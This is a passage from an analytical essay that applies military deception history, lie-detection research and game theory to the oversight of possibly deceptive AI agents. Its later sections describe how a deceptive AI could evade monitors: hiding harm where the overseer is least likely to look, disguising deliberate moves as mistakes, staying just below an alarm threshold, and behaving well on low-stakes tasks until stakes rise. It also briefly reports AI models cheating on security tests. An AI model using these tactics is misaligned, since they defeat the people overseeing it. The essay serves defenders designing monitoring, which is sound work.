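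This double bluff worked only if the Germans were alert enough to notice the disclosure and conclude that the attack would come elsewhere. A less alert opponent would have kept believing the first deception and expected the attack in the right place. Whaley inferred that a planner who learns that the enemy has exposed his deception may still succeed by carrying out the attack the enemy has just ruled out.

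Network defenders have proposed using the same method on intruders. Many networks contain honeypots, which are decoy machines used to watch whoever breaks in. Experienced intruders look out for them, so Yuill and colleagues suggest putting the signs of a honeypot on real machines. They also suggest having a server print vague messages at random. An intruder will take these as proof of detection, while the staff know to ignore them. The signs don't have to be consistent, because a suspicious intruder will attribute any missing evidence to the defender's cunning.

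Yuill and colleagues propose this but report no trial of it. Almeshekah and Spafford describe related work by Neil Rowe and others, who deterred attackers from entering critical systems by making those systems look like honeypots. The approach grew out of tools that attackers had developed to recognise honeypots. An intruder who never checks for traps would still enter the valuable machine, but a careful one would stay out. The defender, who is the deceiver here, therefore benefits from the attacker's suspicion.

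### Suspicion that misfired by itself

In other cases nobody planned to exploit the target's suspicion, and sometimes nobody was lying. On 10 January 1940, a German aircraft lost its way and came down in Belgium. A staff officer on board was carrying parts of the plan for an attack on the Low Countries, and Belgian soldiers seized the papers before he could burn them all. The documents were so important, and had turned up so conveniently, that some officials in Belgium and the neighbouring countries suspected the Germans had planted them.

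Whaley's verdict that Belgium rejected the plans is a little too simple, because Belgium still put its army on alert. But Hitler postponed the attack, and when none came that month, anyone who already doubted the documents must have felt confirmed in that doubt. Whaley says postponements also discredited excellent informants just before their final, correct alerts. One was Colonel Oster, a German officer who passed on warnings of the attack.

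He found the same thing more widely. At least one false alarm preceded 17 of the 102 operations that achieved surprise, compared with 3 of the 61 that did not. In at least five of the 17, some alarms were accurate when the informants gave them, but the attacker then changed the date. The targets distrusted these informants because they had checked the predictions against events, which is normally good practice.

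By the time Germany attacked in May, it had moved its main thrust south to the Ardennes, so the genuine plans captured in January had become about as misleading as fakes. A reader who fully trusted them would have expected the heaviest blow further north, where the Allies sent many of their best troops. It is therefore hard to say how much harm the doubts about the plans did, and any benefit to Germany was luck.

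In a simpler case, Israeli military intelligence took Egyptian President Sadat's 1977 offer to visit Jerusalem as cover for an attack. There was no deceiver, and nobody stood to gain from the mistake. The analysts had some reason for suspicion, since Egypt had successfully used deception to hide its preparations for the October 1973 attack. Their error did little harm, because the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, invited Sadat anyway, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. If the decision had been up to the analysts, Israel might have lost that chance, but still without anyone having exploited their suspicion. Heuer thought that such mistakes may be common, and that we seldom hear of them because historians prefer to write about real deceptions.

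### When the target was not suspicious enough

All five planted plans succeeded because the target trusted a document it should have doubted, so the cases above don't show that wartime targets were generally too suspicious. The planners had to keep the target from becoming suspicious, and they often did so by making it work to reach the false conclusion.

Before the 1942 battle of Alam el Halfa in Egypt, the British wanted Rommel's tanks to drive into soft sand. They drew up a false map that marked the area as firm ground and left it in a wrecked scout car for a German patrol to find. The Germans took it, and some of their tanks got stuck during the attack. It is uncertain how much the map contributed, because Rommel was also short of fuel and under heavy air attack. Leaving the map in a wreck made the patrol seem to have found it through its own effort, whereas a British deserter who handed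 it over might have raised questions about his motives.

In Operation MINCEMEAT, which preceded the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British put false letters on a dead body dressed as an officer and let it drift ashore in Spain. The letters, written as correspondence between senior officers, mentioned an Allied plan to attack Greece only in passing. The Germans had to obtain copies through Spanish contacts and piece the meaning together. People tend to trust a conclusion more when they have worked it out themselves, and they are less likely to ask who arranged the evidence.

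Whaley found that a few old ruses keep producing surprise, because success depends mostly on whether the false story is plausible to the target. He disagreed with Ian Colvin, who wrote an early book about MINCEMEAT and assumed that it succeeded partly because the Germans did not suspect the British of using such a method. The British had already dropped false papers for the enemy to find at Gaza in 1917, and a Roman author credits Philip of Macedon with a similar trick in about 340 BC. Knowing that an enemy plants documents evidently does not help a target much in deciding whether a particular document is planted.

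The British also tried to exploit German suspicion and failed. During the war they controlled a number of German agents in Britain and used them to send false reports. Heuer takes this case from the memoir of J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee in charge of these agents. The British decided to sacrifice one agent by having him behave so badly that the Germans would realise he was under British control. This was meant to make the Germans think they knew what a controlled agent looked like, and trust the others more because they behaved differently.

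This double bluff depended on the Germans noticing one deception so that they would miss the rest. But they refused to believe that the agent had changed sides, however blatant his behaviour became. Heuer uses the case to show how firmly people hold on to existing beliefs. The officers who ran the agent may also have had their own reasons for not wanting to find him out. And they had few independent sources in Britain to check him against, which matters because, as the British intelligence scientist R. V. Jones argued, deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information.

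The failure did the British no harm, since the Germans kept trusting all the agents, including the one they were supposed to catch. But it shows that a deceiver who relies on the target's suspicion needs the target both to discover a deception and to reason one step further from it. The Germans did both at the Gothic Line, as Alexander needed, but in the double agent's case they did not discover the deception. A deceiver who only reinforces what the target already believes needs neither, which may be one reason Whaley found that kind of deception so much more often.

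## Do suspicious people detect lies better?

In a typical lie-detection experiment, some volunteers lie or tell the truth on video, and others, the judges, decide which. Psychologists can make the judges more suspicious and count the mistakes that follow. Histories of war rarely record how suspicious a target of deception was, so they cannot show whether a more trusting one would have done better.

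People are bad at detecting lies. In the standard meta-analysis, which Bond and DePaulo published in 2006, judges were correct about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and 48% of the lies. For an overseer, that would mean a hit rate of 48%, a false-alarm rate (truths mistaken for lies) of 39% and a discrimination (d′) of only about 0.2.

### Why judges believe too much

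The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this pattern with truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and that most of the time they don't even consider the possibility of a lie. Levine argues in *When to believe lies* that this default is sensible, because people are mostly honest unless they have a reason not to be, and checking every statement would be too much work.

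His favourite evidence is a lie that researchers often tell in their own experiments, when they have an assistant pose as another volunteer. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) says the real volunteers almost never suspect it, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero.

By contrast, judges in a lie-detection experiment are already thinking about lying because the experimenter has asked them about it. The experiments therefore mostly compare somewhat suspicious judges with more suspicious ones. Even these judges rate too many statements as honest, a tendency called truth bias, and *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* reports a stronger truth bias in language models. Heuer conceded in 1981 that analysts who had never considered deception might benefit from starting to consider it. The near-zero figure for unprompted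 people suggests that he was right about this.

### Raising suspicion on purpose

McCornack and Levine (1990), in *When lovers become leery*, studied 107 unmarried couples and found that, under certain conditions, making people suspicious substantially improved their ability to detect a partner's lies. They proposed that moderate suspicion is best, because people with too little believe everything and people with too much start to doubt the truth. But even the most suspicious group remained truth-biased, and Levine says in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that he has never seen the opposite, a lie bias, in his own data.

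In 2011, Kim and Levine tested again whether moderate suspicion is best for detecting lies. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 judges, who then watched taped interviews in which people denied having cheated. More suspicion raised accuracy on lies and lowered it on truths, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The results fitted this pattern better than the predicted peak in overall accuracy at moderate suspicion.

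A lower threshold would produce this result. Researchers could miss the effect because a single average over truths and lies hides both changes. With discrimination as poor as 0.2, and as many lies as truths, the best possible threshold gives 54% accuracy and the worst gives 50%, so suspicion that only moves the threshold can change accuracy by at most four percentage points.

Results in the wider literature are more mixed. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) lists several studies in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, perhaps because some of them did not measure accuracy on truths and lies separately. In a 1994 experiment, suspicion reduced the accuracy of experts but not of novices. In a 1999 experiment, accuracy on lies rose with suspicion, while accuracy on truths was highest when suspicion was moderate, so the original proposal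 may still be partly right.

Experimenters have also studied people who are suspicious by temperament. In *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber (2010) showed people eight simulated job interviews, half of which contained lies, and found that trusting people detected the lies better. One explanation was that wary people avoid situations where they would learn what lying looks like. But *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*, by Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024), found no relation between general trust and accuracy.

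A distrustful outlook may not make people disbelieve more. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) describes three studies with 679 participants. In the first, people who were slow to trust expected others to lie more often, but they were no more likely to reject the 37 doubtful statements they read. These were general claims, such as that alcohol lowers body temperature, and were not presented as coming from someone who might be lying. Still, an overseer's opinion of how common lying is may not reliably predict how it will judge a particular statement.

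### An experiment in which distrust backfired

Stel and colleagues found a much more worrying result. They asked 93 students to watch eight short clips of people who denied stealing $100, half of whom had stolen it. One group had to narrow their eyes while watching and the other to open them wide. Narrowed eyes are associated with distrust, and in a pilot study with 24 people, squinting had made faces seem less trustworthy. The students then rated how deceitful each speaker was, from 1 to 7.

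| Eye position | Average rating of liars | Average rating of truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Wide open (trust) | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Narrowed (distrust) | 3.27 | 4.15 |

The trusting students could tell the liars from the truth-tellers, but the distrustful students rated the truth-tellers as more deceitful than the liars. In a second study, with 54 students and four silent clips of other speakers, squinting students again rated truth-tellers as more deceitful (5.31) than liars (3.19). This time the wide-eyed students could not tell them apart, and neither could a control group with no eye instructions.

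Stel and colleagues thought that distrust makes people deliberate, and that deliberating makes them rely on false beliefs about how liars behave, for instance that liars avert their gaze or blink a lot. In the second study, they asked the students for their reasons and counted the false cues each student mentioned. Students who mentioned more false cues gave higher ratings of deceit.

Levine (2021) accepts that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest statements, but does not accept this explanation for it. Gaze and blinking carry almost no information about lying, so a judge who relies on them is guessing and should be right about half the time. A judge would do much worse than that only if the cue reliably pointed the wrong way or the set of speakers was unusual. Some honest people look shifty and some liars look sincere, and a small sample may happen to include many of both.

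Stel and van Dijk (2021) replied in *Response* that one of the cues does point the wrong way. Many people believe that liars move their hands more, but liars tend to move them less, and 28% of the students had mentioned hand movements. They also argued that distrust differs from suspicion. A suspicious person is uncertain about someone's motives and looks for more information, while a distrustful person already expects the worst, so the results of experiments on suspicion may not hold for distrust. Both sides cite a 2005 training experiment by Levine and others. Levine interprets it as showing that teaching people the wrong cues did not push their accuracy below chance, whereas Stel and van Dijk list it among studies that found below-chance accuracy.

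The false cues explain only a small part of the result. When Stel and colleagues controlled for them in their regression, the effect of distrust shrank by about a fifth, from 0.59 to 0.48. Stel and van Dijk acknowledge that another mechanism may be involved.

Levine's point about the speakers is stronger, because the first study used eight speakers and the second used four. In the second study, each student judged a single clip, and there were only about nine students for each combination of eye position and honesty. But an odd set of speakers cannot fully explain the first study's result, since both groups watched the same eight clips and reached opposite conclusions. Unless the result was a fluke, squinting must have changed how the students judged these particular people. Perhaps the squinting students paid attention to something that was misleading in this set of speakers but would not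 be in a larger one.

Another oddity in the first study is that the squinting students did not rate the speakers as more deceitful overall. Their ratings averaged about 3.7, the same as those of the wide-eyed students, so squinting did not make them generally more suspicious. The reversal would need to be tested with dozens of speakers and a more direct way to induce distrust before anyone relied on it.

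### What training and experience change

Studies of police officers can test whether suspicion improves with practice. *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) compared 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario with 20 students trained in interrogation and 20 untrained students. Each participant watched eight suspects deny a crime that four of them had committed. Training and experience did not improve participants' ability to tell lies from truth, but did make them more likely to judge that a suspect was lying. The investigators were also more confident than the students. Psychologists call this pattern investigator bias.

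The police may have expected suspects to be lying or expected them to be guilty, and either would lead them to disbelieve a denial. Confessions can separate the two, because someone who expects lies would tend to doubt a confession, while someone who expects guilt would tend to believe it. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, recorded ten prison inmates as they confessed, five to their own crimes and five to crimes they had not committed. They played the recordings to 57 investigators and 61 students.

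| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| True confessions believed | 63% | 64% |
| False confessions believed | 46% | 67% |
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 48% |

The investigators accepted more of the false confessions, so they were biased towards guilt. A bias towards seeing lies everywhere would have made them reject more confessions. Suspecting someone can evidently make people credulous about any statement that incriminates that person. Investigators with more years of service were less accurate.

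The investigators may have brought habits from a job in which most confessions are true. Kassin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they told everyone that half of the confessions were false. This removed the bias, and investigators judged 52% of the confessions true, down from 65%. But they still could not tell true confessions from false ones. Their accuracy was only 48.5%, and they remained more confident than the students.

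Giving people less information helped more. Those who only heard the confessions were right 59% of the time, compared with 48% for those who also saw the inmates. Police manuals recommend looking for visual signs such as slouching and averted eyes, which have little to do with lying, and people who only heard the confessions couldn't use them.

Trying harder does not seem to help either. In an experiment with 151 participants, Porter, McCabe and colleagues (*Genius is 1% Inspiration and 99% Perspiration or is It?*, 2007) found that highly motivated judges were less accurate than less motivated ones. They suggest that over-enthusiasm may contribute to investigator bias.

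### Why the share of lies matters

Most experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, a convention that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. The convention makes suspicion look harmless. A formula by Hee Sun Park and Levine, which Levine explains in *Deception and Deception Detection*, shows what happens with other proportions:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

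Suppose a truth-biased judge recognises 67% of truths and 34% of lies. If half of the statements are honest, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 50.5%. If 90% are honest, it is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 63.7%. The judge can hardly tell truths from lies, and is no better at it in the second case. Accuracy rises because more of the statements are honest, and a trusting person gets those right more often.

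Suppose suspicion makes people ten percentage points more accurate at judging lies and ten points less accurate at judging truths, as Kim and Levine's work suggests.

| Judge | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Overall, 50% honest | Overall, 90% honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67% | 34% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| More suspicious | 57% | 44% | 50.5% | 55.7% |
| Believes everyone | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

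Suspicion doesn't change a judge's overall accuracy when half of the statements are lies, but it lowers accuracy by eight percentage points when one in ten is a lie. Out of 100 statements at that rate, a suspicious judge catches one more lie and wrongly accuses nine more honest people. Suspicion is then worthwhile only if a missed lie does more than nine times as much harm as a false accusation. A missed lie about a support agent's tickets probably doesn't do that much harm, but a missed lie about sabotage might.

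Park and Levine (2017), in *The effects of truth-lie base-rates on deception detection accuracy in Korea*, tested the formula's prediction by varying the proportion of honest denials among those that people judged. Accuracy rose linearly with that proportion. But the judge in the table's bottom row, who believes everyone, is right 90% of the time and never catches a liar. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well an overseer finds rare deceptions.

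### Questions matter more than suspicion

Larger improvements come from changing what the judge hears. Levine (2023), in *Deception detection and question effects*, had 81 South Korean students watch interviews with Americans. The students' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65%, depending on the interview questions. Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, found a similar range, from 32% to 73%, in the last of six experiments. With equal numbers of truths and lies and no bias toward either answer, 73% accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 1.2, an increase over the average judge's 0.2 that no change of threshold could produce.

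Useful questions tend to draw different answers from honest and dishonest people. If a manager asks a support agent whether it resolved a ticket, the agent will say yes whether or not it did. If the manager asks which customer confirmed the repair and when, a false answer is easier to check. A badly chosen question can draw answers that make honest people sound guilty, which is how accuracy can fall to 30%.

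Suspicious-sounding questions don't necessarily make lies easier to detect. In *The Impact of Accusatory, Non-Accusatory, Bait, and False Evidence Questioning*, Levine, Shulman and colleagues (2013) gave 104 people a chance to cheat for money and then interviewed them in one of four styles. The style made little difference to the accuracy of the 157 judges who watched the tapes. Interviewers who pretended to have evidence did get more confessions, 80% compared with 20% for the non-accusatory style.

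People who watch someone being questioned become more inclined to believe the answers, but no better at telling whether they are true. Researchers call this the probing effect. An overseer who knows that an agent has been interviewed may likewise trust it more than the interview justifies.

The best results come from questioners who actively pursue information. Medical Xpress (2014) describes three studies in which volunteers had a chance to cheat in a trivia game for cash, and active questioners detected deception with 97.8% accuracy. These questioners had a much easier task than most overseers do, because they knew exactly what the offence would be and when it could have happened.

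Experience can make bad questions more harmful. In two of the experiments by Levine and colleagues, certain questions led federal investigators to the wrong answer more often than not, but did not have this effect on students. The investigators presumably had firmer ideas about what a guilty answer sounds like. If so, their confident preconceptions made them misread the evidence, which is closer to what Heuer feared than anything in the experiments on suspicion.

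### Whether the liar gains

Kim and Levine's experiment shows that suspicion can harm honest speakers, but it doesn't show exploitation in the strict sense, because suspicious judges caught more of the liars.

The first study by Stel and colleagues is the exception, because distrustful students rated liars as less deceitful than trusting students did. In their second study, distrust did not significantly change students' ratings of liars and worsened only their ratings of truth-tellers. If the first result held up with more speakers, it would be direct experimental evidence that distrust can benefit a liar who does nothing to exploit it.

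The experiments also leave out much of what Heuer's argument depends on. A judge watching a stranger deny cheating has no long-held belief about that stranger to defend and no awkward earlier report to dismiss as a trick, so there is little opportunity for the selective doubt that makes alertness dangerous. The liars also recorded their denials without knowing how suspicious their judges would be, so they could not plan around that suspicion, as Alexander planned around his opponent's at the Gothic Line.

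## How many steps ahead should an overseer reason?

A deceptive AI that can plan around an overseer's suspicion will try to predict what the overseer expects, and a careful overseer will try to allow for that. The AI can then allow for the overseer's adjustment, and the reasoning has no natural stopping point.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied a version of this regress in which two sides fear attack from each other. Each also fears what the other fears, and these fears may compound until an attack looks much more likely than it did at first. Schelling asked whether rational players who understand their situation can still fall victim to this logic. Each further step of reasoning adds to the fear in his problem, whereas for an overseer choosing where to look, a further step can reverse the previous step's conclusion.

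### A game with two items

Suppose an agent has made two changes to a program, one that looks suspicious and one that looks innocent, and has hidden something harmful in one of them. The overseer has time to inspect only one. An overseer who inspects the harmful change finds the harm 90% of the time if that change looks suspicious and 60% of the time if it looks innocent. An overseer who inspects the wrong change finds nothing.

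An overseer who goes by appearances inspects the suspicious-looking change. A deceiver who knows this hides the harm in the innocent-looking one, so the overseer catches nothing. An overseer who foresees this inspects the innocent-looking change and catches 60%. A deceiver who foresees that double-bluffs by putting the harm in the suspicious-looking change, and the overseer again catches nothing. An overseer who foresees the double bluff goes back to inspecting the suspicious-looking change.

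Reasoning further helps only if it puts the overseer exactly one step ahead of the deceiver. An overseer two steps ahead of a simple deceiver looks in the wrong place, just like one who hasn't thought about the matter at all.

The overseer can avoid the regress by choosing at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The table shows the outcomes for different probabilities that the overseer inspects the suspicious-looking change, assuming the deceiver knows the probability but not the result of the draw.

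| How often the overseer inspects the suspicious-looking change | Caught if the harm is there | Caught if the harm is in the other change | Caught if the deceiver picks the safer place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | 48% | 18% |
| 40% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 70% | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| Always | 90% | 0% | 0% |

To find the best probability, p, we make the two hiding places equally risky:

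0.9p = 0.6(1 − p), so p = 0.4

At 40%, the overseer catches 36% of the harm whatever the deceiver does. The overseer checks the easier-to-check change less often because each inspection there is more likely to succeed, so it needs fewer inspections to make hiding harm there as risky as hiding it in the other change.

The overseer can't guarantee catching the harm more than 36% of the time. If the deceiver also randomises, and puts the harm in the suspicious-looking change 40% of the time, then inspecting that change catches the harm 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time, and inspecting the other catches it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.

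Suppose an overseer becomes more suspicious of anything that looks wrong, and raises the share of inspections it spends on such things from 40% to 70%. A deceiver who knows this can exploit the overseer in the strict sense, doing better than before because the overseer now catches it only 18% of the time. But an overseer who grows suspicious of innocent appearances, and cuts that share from 40% to 20%, also catches the deceiver only 18% of the time. Suspicion harms both overseers only because it leads them to favour one place too much, in a way the deceiver can predict.

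The 40% rule can be public. The overseer has to hide only the result of each draw, and it should use a real source of randomness, because a deceiver might be able to reproduce any reasoning the overseer uses to choose. The risk is higher when a monitor and the agent it watches are closely related models.

If the deceiver is simple and always hides harm in the innocent-looking change, the overseer would catch 60% by always inspecting that change, compared with 40% by randomising. Suppose the overseer thinks the deceiver is either of this simple kind or a clever one that knows the overseer's rule. The overseer should keep randomising unless it is more than 60% sure that the deceiver is simple. If it is, it should always inspect the innocent-looking change and accept that a clever deceiver will get through.

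### What the game leaves out

In the game, the overseer always has something to find. Real overseers mostly handle honest work, so they must also consider false alarms and the base rate of deception, which the game leaves out. A real deceiver can also decide not to deceive. With a 36% chance of being caught, it would do better to stay honest if its loss from being caught were more than about 1.8 times its gain from success (0.64 / 0.36).

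The deceiver in the game can use either hiding place equally easily. In practice, an agent may find it hard to make harmful code look innocent, in which case it makes sense to check suspicious-looking code more often. The overseer also has to know roughly how well its inspections work. If it overestimates the 60%, it will check the innocent-looking change too rarely.

The timing of inspections can also give away information. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* points out that a company's security staff have to fit their checks around its working day, while an intruder can act at any hour. An overseer who chooses what to inspect at random but always inspects on Monday morning is still partly predictable.

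Finally, the game is played only once. When players meet repeatedly, a deceiver's past choices may reveal what it knows or how it tends to behave. *Dynamic Deception* analyses repeated play between a player with private information and one without. The informed player gradually loses its advantage by using it, so the returns to deception diminish. An overseer that keeps good records may therefore do better over time than the one-off game suggests.

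### When deep reasoning backfires

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, used computer simulations to study what happens when one player reasons much more deeply than the other. Their agents played twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. They split the money as proposed if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses.

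The agents differ in depth, the number of layers of other agents' thinking they can represent. Senders have odd depths and receivers have even ones. Each agent assumes that a strategic opponent is exactly one level below it.

| Depth | Role | Whom it imagines facing | How it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Sender | Nobody | Makes random offers, or haggles by a fixed rule |
| 0 | Receiver | A sender of depth −1 | Works out which kind it is facing and responds to that |
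| 1 | Sender | A receiver of depth 0 | Poses as a random sender |
| 2 | Receiver | A sender of depth 1, or a random one | Looks for the pose and tries to deceive the sender in return |

The haggling sender opens by offering nothing. It raises its offer when the receiver refuses and lowers it when the receiver accepts, up to a fixed limit. The depth 0 receiver models this behavior, so it keeps refusing until the offers stop improving. With a random sender, whose offers don't depend on refusals, it accepts anything above its own minimum. It can usually tell the two senders apart from the first offer.

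The depth 1 sender takes advantage of this. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a haggler would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and that refusing is pointless. The sender then offers as little as the receiver will take. The receiver never corrects its mistake, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of identical low offers as any other particular sequence.

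A depth 2 receiver benefits from its extra suspicion when the sender is a real deceiver. It recognizes this trick, and it can also refuse low offers to make the sender overestimate the receiver's minimum, which gets it better offers from some senders.

The depth 2 receiver has trouble with a simple sender. If the sender is random, the receiver has to consider that the randomness might be faked, and it takes five rounds on average to decide that it isn't, while the depth 0 receiver needs two.

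The depth 2 receiver loses more against the haggler. It expects a strategic sender to open with a fairly high offer, since that is how the pose begins. The haggler opens with low offers, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts most of what it offers. The haggler improves its offers only after a refusal, so they stay low, and the receiver rarely sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

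Alon and colleagues present these results as a possible explanation of paranoia, in which a person sees malicious trickery where there is none. That fits the receiver's slowness to recognize the random sender better than its mistake with the haggler, where it ends up believing that nobody is plotting. It loses to the haggler because it can consider only a clever deceiver or pure chance, and the haggler is neither. An overseer could make the same mistake with an agent that cuts corners in a simple way and would stop if somebody objected.

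The haggler gains from the receiver's sophistication without deceiving anyone, so this is not strictly exploitation, but the overseer is just as badly off.

The false belief in a plot also depends on the receiver seeing the sender's behaviour as intentional. In the main simulations, agents nearly always chose the action they valued most, so an odd offer looked deliberate. Alon and colleagues then made everyone's choices much noisier. The depth 2 receiver still misread a random sender, but now mistook it for a harmless player with erratic choices rather than a malicious one.

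This condition matters for AI agents, which make many strange mistakes because they lack ability. An overseer that treats every mistake as deliberate will suspect deception in ordinary errors, but a deceptive AI can easily disguise its moves as mistakes if the overseer attributes them all to incompetence. The simulations can't show how often either happens in practice, and they involved no human players or language models.

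The receiver errs partly because it can't consider that a strategic opponent might be two or three levels below it. Alon and colleagues suggest letting an agent spread its belief over all the lower depths, or letting it reason less deeply once it has learned that its partner isn't trying to deceive it. The first would need more computation. Either would probably serve an overseer better than fixing the number of steps in advance.

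### Noticing that an opponent fits no known type

Spreading belief over lower depths doesn't help against an opponent who reasons more deeply than the overseer can. The depth 0 receiver cannot represent a sender that pretends to be random in order to fool it, but it might still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) compares this to guards in an ant colony. A parasite may look like an ant, but the guards can spot it by its behaviour if it eats and never works.

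Their defence adds two checks to the receiver's ordinary reasoning. For each type of sender that it knows about, the receiver asks:

- Is this sequence of offers typical of that type? One version of the check compresses the sequence with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. A long run of identical offers shrinks far more than a random sequence usually does.
- Is the total reward so far within the range that this type of sender would normally produce?

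The first check catches what the receiver's ordinary reasoning misses. Any single sequence of random offers is as likely as any other, but most random sequences look varied, so a flat one stands out. A deceiver can't easily pass the second check, because it profits by leaving the receiver with less than the receiver expected.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types remain, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it uses minimax, preparing for the most harmful thing the opponent could do. The 40% rule in the inspection game is a minimax choice.

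Without the defence, the deceptive sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected it to. With the defence, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40% in one of the settings tested. Much of the defence's effect came from the threat to refuse everything, because the sender could foresee it. To avoid setting off the alarm, the sender varied its offers and made some better ones, which reduced its profit.

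A smaller gap between the players doesn't always mean that the receiver earns more, and no setting was best against every sender. With some settings, the receiver earned less than half as much against one type of deceiver as it would have without any defence, since refusing an offer reduces both sides' rewards. Strict settings also led the receiver to refuse genuinely random senders, who could do nothing to satisfy it. Alon and colleagues note that an oversensitive alarm can produce something like paranoia even in an agent that doesn't reason deeply.

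The receiver can reduce false alarms by practising on the types of opponent it knows, but it can't measure how many deceivers it will miss, because by definition it has no model of them. Developers who tune AI monitors have a similar problem when they lack examples of the deceptions that matter. An opponent that reasons more steps ahead than the receiver can also work out exactly when the alarm will sound and stop just short of it. The defence limits how much this opponent can take, but doesn't prevent deception altogether.

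Even so, it reverses the mistake that Heuer feared, in which an alert analyst dismisses a report that doesn't fit his beliefs as a trick and keeps those beliefs. When the evidence fits poorly, the receiver in these simulations distrusts its own model of the opponent instead. It becomes suspicious only after this mismatch appears, and it doesn't have to guess what the opponent is plotting.

### Saving a deception for when it matters

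A deceiver may pass every check for a long time by behaving well. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when someone should use a resource that makes surprise possible, such as a double agent or a broken code. Using it risks revealing it, so the owner may do better to save it until more is at stake.

He illustrated the problem with a dice game. His results match a game in which you can either stop and collect twice the number rolled, in dollars, or pay the number rolled to throw again. On average, stopping at the first roll earns $7, while waiting for a six loses $3. The best strategy is to wait for a three or higher, which earns an average of $8.25.

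Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to secret methods of breaking into computers. Two properties decide how long the owner should wait. Persistence (P) is the chance that the method will still work next time if the owner doesn't use it now. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next time if the owner does. The owner chooses the lowest stakes at which it will act. If q is the chance that the stakes reach that level, g is the average gain when they do, and w discounts future gains, the method's value A is:

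A = q(g + wSA) + (1 − q)wPA

The first part covers the occasions when the owner acts, and the second covers those when it waits. Solving for A gives:

A = qg / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes, from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. Acting on every roll gives a value of 5.47, waiting for a three or higher gives 5.77, and waiting for a six gives 2.94, so a little patience is best. Patience helps much more when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as when the stakes double with each number on the die, from 1 up to 32.

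| Chance of surviving if unused (P) | Chance of surviving use (S) | Best policy when stakes run from 1 to 6 | Best policy when stakes double from 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | Act at 3 or more | Act at 8 or more |
| 100% | 50% | Act at 4 or more | Act at 16 or more |
| 100% | 10% | Act at 5 or more | Act only at 32 |

A deceiver following the policy in the bottom right corner behaves well on five rolls out of six, and those five are always the ones with lower stakes. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes.

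Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is deceptive. That includes a 5% chance that it is an impatient deceiver, which would certainly misbehave during a long run of minor tasks, and a 5% chance that it is a patient one, which would wait for something important. A clean run rules out the impatient kind, so the overseer's estimate falls to about 5% (0.05 / 0.95). More minor tasks won't reduce it further, because all the remaining risk comes from patient deceivers.

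Real governments don't always wait long enough. In 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and China stopped exporting rare earths, minerals that Japanese electronics makers needed. Japan released him within three days. But other countries then invested in new sources, so China could not use the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for a more serious dispute, though they admit that such a decision is hard to second-guess from outside.

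AI agents don't seem very patient at present. The models that AISI caught cheating in its security tests did so when little was at stake, which is some evidence that they aren't saving their misbehaviour for higher stakes. That evidence wouldn't apply to a future model that never cheats on low-stakes tasks.

In the model, an overseer can also affect when a deceiver acts. If the overseer often changes its methods, a trick that works today may not work next month, so persistence falls and the deceiver has a reason to act sooner, at lower stakes. Better detection after the fact reduces stealth, which gives the deceiver a reason to wait for higher stakes. With P at 0.8, cutting S from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the value of the trick from 12.5 to 4.29, but it also changes the best policy from acting on every roll to waiting for a three or more, so the overseer sees fewer small offences that might have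 served as a warning.

When the stakes never change, the deceiver gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod noted that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, for example by withdrawing troops gradually, so that neither side ever has an especially good moment to break it. Splitting a dangerous task into smaller parts might have a similar effect on an AI agent.

His model assumes that the deceiver knows the current stakes and can't change them. An AI agent may be unsure whether a task is real or a test, which makes it harder to wait for the right moment. But it might be able to raise the stakes itself by gradually gaining access to more important systems. Also, only the deceiver makes decisions in the model, so the overseer never responds to the deceiver's policy.

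### Matching suspicion to the stakes

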